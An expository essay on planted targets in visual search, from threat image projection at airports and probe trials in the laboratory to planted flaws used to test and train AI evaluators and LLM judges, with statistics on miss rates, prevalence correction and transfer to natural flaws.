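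The projected threats don't always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 images from its machines. The officers found 34% unrealistic. Some threats were in impossible positions, and others were where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat added to a bag.

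Officers at that airport detected 88% of projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats they would catch, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. Officers might also learn to look for oddly placed objects instead of weapons. The scores may still be good enough for comparing officers, because those who do well on projected threats also do well on a certification test.

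It is much harder to establish whether the system helps officers find real weapons. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Catchpole and colleagues in which threat detection improved at airports that had adopted the system, compared with those that had not. Officers also said it made the job more engaging. That is encouraging, but the airports may have differed in other ways. The US government also restricts access to its performance data, so outside researchers can't easily check.

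High scores on projected threats are not very reassuring by themselves. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cite miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, compared with 12% for the projected threats at Riz à Porta's airport. The figures come from different tests, so we can't use the gap to measure how much easier projected threats are to catch than real ones.

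### Bursts of common targets

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence on whether injection helps. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including having people search in pairs, forcing them to answer more slowly, mixing common targets with rare ones, and putting several targets in one display. According to Peltier and Becker, the only change that helped people find rare targets was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer.

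*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a partial exception from the same set of experiments. When people were looking for any kind of tool, seeing one tool often helped them find a rarer one. But seeing a water bottle, which appeared in 44% of the images, did not help them find a gun, which appeared in 1%.

The experiment with bursts simulated a baggage search. After 300 practice images, people searched 1,000 images without feedback, and 2% of these contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images each, with targets in half the images, which added 200 targets to the 20 in the main task. People did not miss a larger share of the rare targets than of the common ones. However, they raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had made their criterion more lenient without making them better at recognising weapons.

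The aim was to get people to keep their high-prevalence criterion while they searched for rare targets. *Curing the prevalence effect in visual search* (2010) explains that this would be enough if misses are much worse than false alarms. Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback helped because people received it only during the bursts, so they based their estimate of how common targets were on the bursts and carried it over to the images without feedback.

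In Wolfe's later study of new airport officers, the fourth set of bags was a single burst of this kind. In 2011, Evans and colleagues tried a burst with cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. According to Chen and Howe, the bursts in both studies made the criterion more lenient, and the effect carried over to the images that followed. The bursts also raised d′, unlike in the 2007 experiment. Chen and Howe's explanation is that a burst can restore discriminability only where rarity had reduced it.

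Chen and Howe cite evidence that the benefit of a burst wears off over a few dozen images. A baggage officer who spends three to five seconds on each bag gets through that many in two or three minutes, so an airport would need to repeat the bursts constantly.

Other attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including showing searchers which parts of a display they had not looked at and presenting half of the items at a time. Filming people while they searched improved their detection overall, but they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

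### Probes scattered through the work

Becker and colleagues tested whether injected targets would work as well if they were spread out, as they are in threat image projection. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among similar L shapes. Each student completed one block of 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T, and another block of 250 ordinary displays plus 50 extra ones. Students received feedback only on the extra displays, where a red circle marked any target for three seconds.

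Roughly half of the students saw the extra displays in one burst halfway through, and half of those displays contained a T. For the other students, the extra displays were scattered at random and all contained a T. Becker and colleagues call these probe trials.

Both methods helped students find more targets in the ordinary displays, and the improvement did not differ reliably between them. False alarm rates stayed below 2.2%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the scattered probes contained 50 targets and the burst only 25. Probes have practical advantages, since they interrupt the real work only briefly and can show when a screener's performance drops and they need a break.

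The second experiment tested whether probes help people find a different target. The 160 participants looked for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs, and each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained each target. The table shows the gain in detection rate on ordinary displays, divided by how much that gain varied between people.

| Share of probes that contained this target | Standardised gain in detection |
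|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

The gain was generally larger for targets that appeared in more of the probes. The 50% figure probably breaks the pattern because the researchers combined the results for both targets in that condition, which gave them twice as many trials per person and made the scores less noisy. A target that never appeared in the probes did not benefit, and the small drop in its detection rate could easily be due to chance.

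To find out why probes helped, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 people in a third experiment. They used larger displays of 24 items, with one target in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. The overall detection rate rose from 68.0% without probes to 75.6% with them.

Most of the improvement came from people looking at more of the targets. They never looked at the target in 17.8% of the displays that contained one without probes, compared with 12.5% with probes. The published rates imply that misses in which people looked at the target but rejected it fell only from about 14% to 12%, which was not a reliable change.

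Probes also changed where people looked first. On displays without a target, people whose probes mostly contained an O tended to look at the Qs before the Ls for about the first 12 places they looked, and people whose probes mostly contained a T did the reverse. Probes did not reliably increase the number of items people checked before giving up, which averaged 16.8 with probes and 16.5 without. But in the other three experiments, people took slightly longer with probes to report that no target was present, so a higher quitting threshold may sometimes contribute.

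In the fourth experiment, only about half of the 81 participants received feedback on the probes. Detection of the frequently probed target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other target showed a statistically nonsignificant rise from 66.9% to 69.9%. The benefit of probes did not depend reliably on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making people think a particular target is more common.

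They still recommend feedback, partly because without it people miss about 30% of the probes, and a missed probe can't change their expectations. They also point out that the group with feedback detected more targets overall, 75.1% compared with 68.0%. But those averages include the block without probes, in which nobody got feedback, and the gap did not differ reliably between the two blocks, so some of it may have existed before anyone received feedback.

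All of these experiments were easier for searchers than real screening. Each target appeared in 10% of ordinary displays, and in the blocks with scattered probes, probes made up between a sixth and a quarter of all displays. People still missed about a quarter of the targets in the last two experiments. None of the experiments tested a condition where real targets were common, so they can't show how much of the low-prevalence effect the probes removed.

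### Guidance or criterion

Becker and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to guidance, meaning that people's attention goes first to items that share features with the target they expect. If probes had lowered people's criterion, the amount of evidence they require before calling an item a target, people should have rejected fewer of the targets they looked at and raised more false alarms. Becker and colleagues detected neither change. But the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found that rarity mainly shifts the criterion, so it would be surprising if a remedy for rarity had no effect on it.

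The false alarm rates are weak evidence against a shift in criterion. In the fourth experiment, people detected an average of 68.7% of the targets without probes and 74.4% with them. If the false alarm rate without probes were 1% of displays without a target, a more lenient criterion alone could produce this increase in detection while raising the false alarm rate only to about 1.6%. Each person saw 120 ordinary displays without a target, so that is less than one extra false alarm per person. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′ or the criterion.

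The eye-tracking results are stronger evidence, because they show directly that people looked at more of the targets. They may also be compatible with the meta-analysis. When people expect an O, they look at more things that resemble an O. If these are easy to dismiss, as a Q is, people find more targets with few extra false alarms, which looks like better discriminability. In a mammogram, a harmless lump can be hard to dismiss even after a long look. Drawing attention to more such lumps would increase both detections and false alarms, much as a more lenient criterion would.

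Becker and colleagues call for tests on harder tasks that would produce enough false alarms to measure both quantities. Chen and Howe had already run a similar test, but with a different kind of injection and without eye tracking.

### Catch trials against a second reader

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each screening mammogram independently, and a third reviews it if they disagree. Chen and Howe tested whether the second reader's time would be better spent on injected targets, which they called catch trials. If only one person reads each real image, every reader has half as many real images to read and can use the time saved to look at extra images with known targets.

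They simulated both systems with students. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images, and the catch trials raised the overall prevalence to 44%, which takes about seven injected images for every ten real ones. The students received feedback only on the catch trials. In one experiment, they looked for a faint T on a noisy background. In the other, they looked for fuzzy discs that imitated malignant tumours among sharp-edged discs that imitated benign ones.

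Chen and Howe resampled their results to estimate the odds that each measure was higher with catch trials than with double reading.

| Measure | Letters | Simulated tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| False alarm rate | 6 to 1 | Over 1,000 to 1 |
| d′ | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

Catch trials probably helped students find more targets in both experiments. With the simulated tumours, however, the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that this would be too great a burden on a screening service and advised against a clinical trial.

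Chen and Howe compared catch trials with a second reader, not with one reader working without help, so the result doesn't show that catch trials are useless. The evidence is also limited, because only seven pairs of students did the initial double reading and the final review worked differently in the two systems. With catch trials, either of two reviewers could confirm a reader's suspicion, which may have added some of the false alarms.

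The students knew that the researchers had added fake targets to raise the prevalence, but their criterion still seems to have become more lenient. This is useful because employers can't easily deceive professionals for years. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment that did use deception. When people correctly reported no target, the experimenters told them 20% of the time that they had missed one. This also raised both detections and false alarms.

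Researchers disagree about how much a second reader helps. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites a laboratory mammogram task in which Kunar and colleagues found that pairs missed significantly fewer targets than individuals. It also cites work by Menneer and colleagues, who reduced misses by assigning each searcher a different kind of target.

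Hadjipanayi and colleagues changed the rewards instead of adding targets. Online volunteers searched for three targets, some rarer than others, and earned points towards a lottery. When the rarer targets were worth more points, volunteers found them faster and missed fewer than when all targets were worth the same. The low-prevalence effect shrank but did not disappear.

### Looking for the closest match

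Another approach removes the decision about whether a target is present. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick the item in each display that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was present. They called this method similarity search. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, they found a strong low-prevalence effect under ordinary instructions but could not detect one with similarity search.

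The drawback is that people pick something in every display. At an airport, screeners would pick out the most suspicious item in every bag, and somebody would still have to decide which bags to open. Becker and colleagues describe how Gillies and Kosovicheva added that decision in 2025. People first picked the item most similar to the target and then said whether it was a target, and the low-prevalence effect returned in the second answer.

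This suggests that getting people to look at the most suspicious item isn't always enough, because they can still be too reluctant to call it a target. This is evidence that guidance doesn't fully explain the low-prevalence effect, even if guidance explains much of the benefit that Becker and colleagues found with probes.

### Targets that nobody thought to inject

Most of the evidence that injection helps concerns targets that resemble the injected ones. In Becker's second experiment, people became better at finding one letter but not another in the same displays. Wolfe's participants did no better at finding guns after seeing many water bottles.

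Training officers on known weapons has a similar limit. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had people search for knives in X-rayed bags over five sessions. The participants improved, but eye tracking showed that they had become better only at recognising knives, not at scanning the bags. Kramer told the University of Illinois news bureau that people trained on one set of weapons should not be expected to do equally well with another kind, because "there wasn't a lot of transfer".

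The injected target doesn't have to be an exact copy, though. In the 2007 burst experiment, the guns and knives in the bursts were different from the ones in the main task, and people still found more of the weapons in the main task. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied mix of guns, knives and bombs might lead people to search for weapons in general. They have not tested this. They deliberately chose letters with no features in common, so real weapons might produce more transfer.

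A broader library also means that each kind of threat appears less often. In Becker's second experiment, a target that appeared in ten of the 50 probes gained only a little. Dividing 50 probes equally among 25 kinds of threat would leave two of each. An airport could add probes, but officers would then spend more of their time on artificial threats, and the library would still lack any weapon its designers hadn't imagined.

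The same gap limits what detection rates for injected targets can measure. An officer who finds every projected gun gets a perfect score but may still miss an unfamiliar bomb.

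## Planted flaws in the testing and training of AI evaluators

Developers plant flaws in AI outputs to measure how many an evaluator misses and to train it to miss fewer. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. Planting can supply hundreds of examples of a flaw that occurs naturally once in 10,000 outputs. The main doubt is whether an evaluator that catches planted flaws will also catch natural ones.

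### How many flaws a test needs

If one output in 10,000 is flawed, a tester has to label about a million outputs to find 100 natural flaws. At a minute per output, the labeling would take more than eight years of full-time work. Planting 300 flaws is far quicker, and the larger sample gives a tighter limit on the evaluator's miss rate.

If an evaluator misses a share m of flaws, the chance that it catches all of n independent flaws is (1 − m)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/m. A tester who sees no misses among n flaws can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no misses, the upper limit is 1% for 300 planted flaws and 3% for 100 natural ones. One miss among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

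The limit applies only to the kinds of flaw the tester planted. Catching 300 wrong doses is no evidence that an evaluator would notice a missing allergy warning. Farrow and colleagues planted 13 types of medical error, and the same assurance for each type would take 300 flaws of each, or 3,900 in total. The flaws also have to differ from each other. Mohammadi's 50 runs with an invented promise used only four invented sentences, so they are weaker evidence about invented promises in general than runs with 50 different sentences would be.

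A 1% miss rate may also be too high. If a model writes 100 million outputs and one in 10,000 is flawed, an evaluator that misses 1% of the flaws lets 100 through.

The false alarm rate is much easier to measure when flaws are rare, because almost all ordinary outputs are sound. If an evaluator flags 1% of ordinary outputs and only 0.01% of ordinary outputs are flawed, its false alarm rate must be between about 0.99% and 1%. People who already know roughly how rare flaws are can work this out without labeling any outputs.

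### The same output with and without the flaw

A high detection rate means little by itself, so testers also run the evaluator on sound answers. A paired test uses the same answers with and without the planted flaw, and it measures the paired discrimination that Mohammadi and Ghafouri reported.

Any set of sound answers would expose an evaluator that flags everything, but pairing each flawed answer with a sound version also tests whether the evaluator responds to the flaw itself. If the flawed answers were mostly about medicine and the sound ones mostly about cooking, an evaluator could score well by flagging medical answers. When the two versions of an answer differ in one number, only that number can explain a difference in the verdicts. The evaluator should see each version in a separate call, since in ordinary use it has no corrected copy to compare against.

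An evaluator can also flag a flawed answer for the wrong reason, such as a harmless oddity in another paragraph. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a study of OpenAI's bug-finding model CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues guarded against this by asking human raters whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug.

### Estimating how common flaws are

A developer may want to know what share of a model's outputs is flawed, not only how good the evaluator is. The share that the evaluator flags is a poor answer, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. With prevalence p,

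share flagged = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

Solving for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

p = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for LLM judges and derives confidence intervals for it. The developer measures the judge's two rates on a calibration set of outputs that people have labelled. The mix of flawed and sound outputs in this set need not match the mix in use, because the formula depends only on how the judge treats each kind. The set can therefore be half flawed, which makes planted flaws a suitable way to build it. The paper also shows that several rival corrections become biased when the two mixes differ.

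Suppose an evaluator detects 90% of flaws and has a false alarm rate of 1%. The last column of the table shows what happens if its false alarm rate in use is 1.1% but the developer still puts 1% into the formula.

| True prevalence | Share flagged | Corrected estimate | Corrected estimate if the false alarm rate is really 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 1% | 1.1% |
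| 0.01% | 1.009% | 0.01% | 0.12% |

The small mistake hardly matters when 10% of outputs contain flaws, but when one in 10,000 does, it makes flaws look 12 times as common as they are.

Even without such a mistake, the false alarm rate is hard to estimate precisely. If the evaluator wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 sound outputs in the calibration set, its true false alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At a true prevalence of 1%, the corrected estimate could then fall between 0.1% and 1.6%. When flaws are rare, an error in the detection rate, which planted flaws are used to measure, matters less. If that rate were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would be off by about a tenth.

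If one output in 10,000 is flawed, the developer would need about five million labelled sound outputs to distinguish the corrected estimate from zero with reasonable confidence. The developer can't substitute unlabelled outputs, because any flaws among them are what the developer is trying to count. Hand-labelling 40,000 random outputs and finding around four flaws would be just as precise. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction gives a better estimate than a direct count with the same number of labels. For a judge that correctly classifies 90% of both flawed and sound outputs, the share of flawed outputs has to be between 17% and 83%. For a judge that correctly classifies 99% of each, it has to be between about 1% and 99%.

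A better method for rare flaws is to check every flagged output by hand. Of 100,000 outputs, the evaluator in the table would flag about 1,009, and reviewers checking them would find nine real flaws. Dividing nine by the detection rate of 90% gives an estimate of ten flaws in all. False alarms no longer distort the result, but the estimate is accurate only if the detection rate is. If the 90% came from planted flaws and the evaluator catches only 45% of natural ones, the true number is 20.

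### When error rates don't carry over

The correction assumes that the judge has the same detection and false alarm rates in use as on the calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong the corrected estimate can be when this assumption fails. In the study, LLM judges marked two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The correction made the estimate less accurate and made the wrong conclusion look certain.

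The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a mismatch in the error rates distorts the result more when J is small. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

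Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates and J for each model, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. But passing this check doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On mathematics questions, J was moderate for both models and did not differ reliably, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

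Fiedler's case involves two models, but a change from planted to natural flaws could cause the same problem. A tester who calibrates an evaluator on planted flaws assumes that it treats natural flaws the same way.

### What balanced accuracy hides

Developers often want a single number to compare evaluators. Ordinary accuracy is a bad choice when flaws are rare, because a program that approves everything scores 99.99% when one output in 10,000 is flawed. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) instead propose averaging the detection rate and the share of sound outputs that the evaluator passes. Approving everything then scores 50%, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, where J is Youden's J, so both measures rank evaluators identically. It also doesn't depend on how many flaws the test set contains.

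They argue that when one model produces flaws more often than another, a judge will measure, on average, J times the true difference, so a judge with a higher J shrinks real differences less. In 100,000 simulated choices between three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

But the simulated models broke the rules in 1% to 50% of their outputs, and the argument weakens when flaws are much rarer. Collot and colleagues give an example of two judges tested on 1,000 outputs, 83 of which contained a violation. The more sensitive judge detected 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 14.5% of the other outputs. The more cautious judge detected 57% and wrongly flagged 7.5%. The more sensitive judge has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 compared with 0.75.

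Suppose they screen a million outputs, of which 100 are flawed. The sensitive judge catches about 19 more flaws but raises 70,000 more false alarms, or about 3,600 for each extra flaw. Balanced accuracy is still higher for the sensitive judge, because at this prevalence it weights one miss the same as 9,999 false alarms. That may be reasonable for lethal errors but would be absurd for formatting mistakes, and the score doesn't show which ratio the developer has accepted.

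The sensitive judge might not be better at comparing models. When flaws are this rare, random variation in the number of false alarms can hide the difference between two models. A judge's ability to detect that difference depends on J divided by the size of that variation, √(false alarm rate × (1 − false alarm rate)). This ratio is 1.74 for the sensitive judge and 1.86 for the cautious one, so the cautious judge would do slightly better despite its lower balanced accuracy.

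Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision and more false alarms, and they advise also checking the separate error rates. For rare catastrophic flaws, it is probably better to start with those separate rates.

### Training on planted flaws

Training on planted flaws gets around the shortage of natural examples, and unlike rebalancing, it adds examples that the evaluator has not seen before. CriticGPT is the best-known case. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell good critiques from bad ones, and they agreed with one another more often than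 when they ranked critiques of unaltered code. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

Some of the benefit carried over to natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and that a person had already found. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people in 63% of comparisons. CriticGPT also had higher precision and recall on these bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training on ordinary data, even without the search step that CriticGPT normally uses to pick the best of many candidate critiques.

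They also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique found a substantial fault 24% of the time. When a second contractor re-rated answers rated flawless, without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. These figures show that the critic could direct reviewers to faults that the first contractor had missed. They don't measure the critic's effect on the review of any one answer, because it had chosen which answers people reviewed in the first case.

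The evidence is weaker for bugs that people find hard. A person had already caught every bug in the natural test set. In another experiment, an early critic did not significantly help contractors judge which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem worked. CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, so the mix of planted flaws can teach an evaluator to ignore some natural ones.

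An earlier study, *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022), found a much larger gap in performance between planted and real bugs. The researchers trained a classifier to spot places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. Half of its training examples contained an artificial bug, and it performed nearly perfectly on a test set made the same way. When the researchers replaced the artificial bugs in the test set with real ones from public code, recall fell by 56 percentage points and precision by 7. When they also added enough correct code to make bugs realistically rare, precision fell to 3%.

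Switching from artificial to real bugs caused the misses, and the rarity of real bugs then made almost every remaining alarm false. Testing only on artificial bugs would have hidden both problems.

He and colleagues got better results by training in two phases. They trained the classifier first on about 147,000 artificial bugs and as many sound functions, then on 626 real bugs among some 119,000 sound functions, so that real bugs made up about 0.5% of the examples in the second phase. Leaving out either phase or mixing the two into one gave worse results. A few hundred real examples can thus correct some of what a model learns from artificial ones, but there may not be that many examples of the rarest catastrophes.

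A more recent attempt had a similar problem, although its planted errors closely matched the natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach small language models to notice mistakes in their own multiplication and Sudoku solutions. A program inserted one to four errors into each solution in a fifth of the training data, and followed each error with an announcement of the mistake and the correct step. To test a model, the researchers cut off a solution just after an error and checked whether the model announced it. The natural errors came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

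| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Wu and colleagues tested whether the program had left out the kinds of error that models really make in multiplication. They took 100 natural errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors at the same point in the solution. For Gemma, the generated errors included an exact copy of the natural error in 99 of 100 cases, yet the trained model missed four fifths of its natural errors.

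Wu and colleagues argue that natural errors depend on their context. The program put errors in random places, whereas a model tends to err where it gives the wrong answer a high probability. Even when their models flagged a mistake, they often repeated it in the next line. An evaluator that doesn't share the writer's weaknesses might do better. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. But LLM judges often assess models from their own family, and the result is a reason for caution in those cases.

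One response is to train a model to plant more convincing flaws. *SPC* (2025) trains a "sneaky generator" to turn correct steps in a model's reasoning into incorrect ones, and a critic to detect them. The generator is rewarded when a real error escapes the critic and penalized when the critic catches it or the altered step isn't a valid error. Because each model has to adapt to the other, the errors shouldn't become too easy to detect. They may still differ from the mistakes other models make, because the generator is rewarded for fooling the critic, not for reproducing those mistakes.

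### Whether artificial faults stand in for real ones

Software engineers have studied a similar question since the 1990s. To judge a set of tests for a program, they make many copies of it, called mutants, each with one small artificial fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. They then count how many mutants the tests detect. The method is useful only if tests that detect mutants also detect real faults.

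*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared 230,000 mutants (copies of a program with a small planted fault) with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five large Java programs. For 73% of the real faults, adding the test that exposed the fault to the developers' other tests also exposed at least one more mutant. Sets of tests that detected more mutants were more likely to detect real faults.

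The other 95 faults had no such link to any mutant. Better rules for making mutants could have covered 32 of them, for example by swapping two arguments or leaving out a step that makes text safe to display. The researchers could think of no suitable rule for the remaining 63.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that larger sets of tests detect more mutants and more real faults. When they compared sets of the same size, the correlation between the two was weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the overall score mostly reflected irrelevant ones. But the sets with the highest scores still found significantly more real faults than random sets of the same size. Mutants were therefore useful for improving tests, even though the scores were poor predictors of how well tests detected real faults.

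An AI evaluator's readiness to flag could mislead testers in the same way as the number of tests. An evaluator that flags more outputs will catch more planted flaws and more natural ones, even if it is no better at recognising either. McAleese and colleagues saw something like this among their critics, since those that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Testers should compare evaluators at the same false alarm rate to find out whether skill with planted flaws carries over to natural ones.

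### Easier flaws, traces and surprises

Some planted flaws are too easy, as critics often assume, but others are harder to detect than natural ones. Papadakis and colleagues cite a study in which faults inserted by hand were much harder to detect than real ones. The bugs inserted for CriticGPT were also more severe than the natural bugs in the comparison and harder for people to catch. By contrast, *RewardBench 2* found that reward models had more trouble with natural errors than with induced ones.

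How testers select the flaws can matter as much as how they make them. OpenAI asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time would pass this check 27% of the time, while one it catches 30% of the time would pass 97% of the time. The rule wasn't strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. MagicSchool instead kept only severe cases that several LLM judges agreed on, which favors flaws that are easier to catch. A miss rate measured on either set partly reflects the selection rule, so it is a poor estimate of the miss rate in actual use.

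Planted flaws can also contain signs that they were planted. When Wu and colleagues asked language models to write the errors, the models often wrote in the text that they were making a mistake, or produced errors that looked unnatural. An evaluator trained on such examples could learn to detect these signs instead of the flaws themselves.

OpenAI looked for obvious traces of editing by training classifiers to tell altered code from the original. Small models had difficulty, which suggests that the edits left no simple traces. Larger models did better, but they may have been recognising the bugs themselves. A more direct check would use the same editing method to make harmless changes, such as replacing one correct example with another. If an evaluator flags these answers more often than unedited ones, it is reacting to the editing.

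The hardest problem is flaws that nobody thought to plant. Suppose they make up 18% of natural flaws, about the share of Java faults for which Just and colleagues could find no rule. An evaluator that caught every flaw of the planted kinds but none of the others would miss 18% of natural flaws, yet a test with 300 planted flaws would put its miss rate below 1%. Planting more flaws of the same kinds would make this estimate look more precise without correcting it.

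Checking a random sample of the outputs that an evaluator passed can reveal unforeseen kinds of flaw, though it takes a lot of work. If people check 30,000 and find no flaws, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 passed outputs has a flaw of any kind, assuming they missed nothing. This doesn't show that the evaluator catches flaws, because they may have been that rare before it screened the outputs.

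### Why planted flaws don't alert a fixed model

Planted targets help people find rare real ones because each one changes what the person expects next. An LLM judge that scores each output in a separate call keeps no record of earlier outputs, so planting 1,000 flaws among the outputs it screens will not change its verdict on the next natural flaw.

Planted flaws affect an evaluator only if they change its weights through fine-tuning or appear in its prompt, either as examples or in a long session that includes its earlier verdicts. Flaws in the prompt may not have the intended effect. In Temkit's experiment, for example, a history full of rejections made models more likely to approve the next item. A developer who only wants the evaluator to flag more readily can lower its threshold or rewrite its instructions. Airports can't reset a baggage officer's criterion so directly, which is one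 reason they need to insert images of weapons into baggage scans.

Planted flaws can still serve as a regular check on a running system's detection rate. If a vendor's upgrade lowers that rate from 90% to 70%, a batch of 100 planted flaws will show the drop at once, whereas natural flaws might take months to reveal it. The developer has to remove the planted outputs afterwards so they don't reach users or enter training data as sound examples.

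Planted flaws might also keep the people who review an evaluator's flags alert, since people carry expectations from one item to the next. If nine of 1,009 flagged outputs contain a real flaw, adding about 100 outputs with planted flaws would raise the share of flawed outputs that reviewers see from about 1% to 10%. The experiments with letters and simulated baggage suggest that this could reduce reviewers' misses, but they would have about a tenth more to read and might raise more false alarms.
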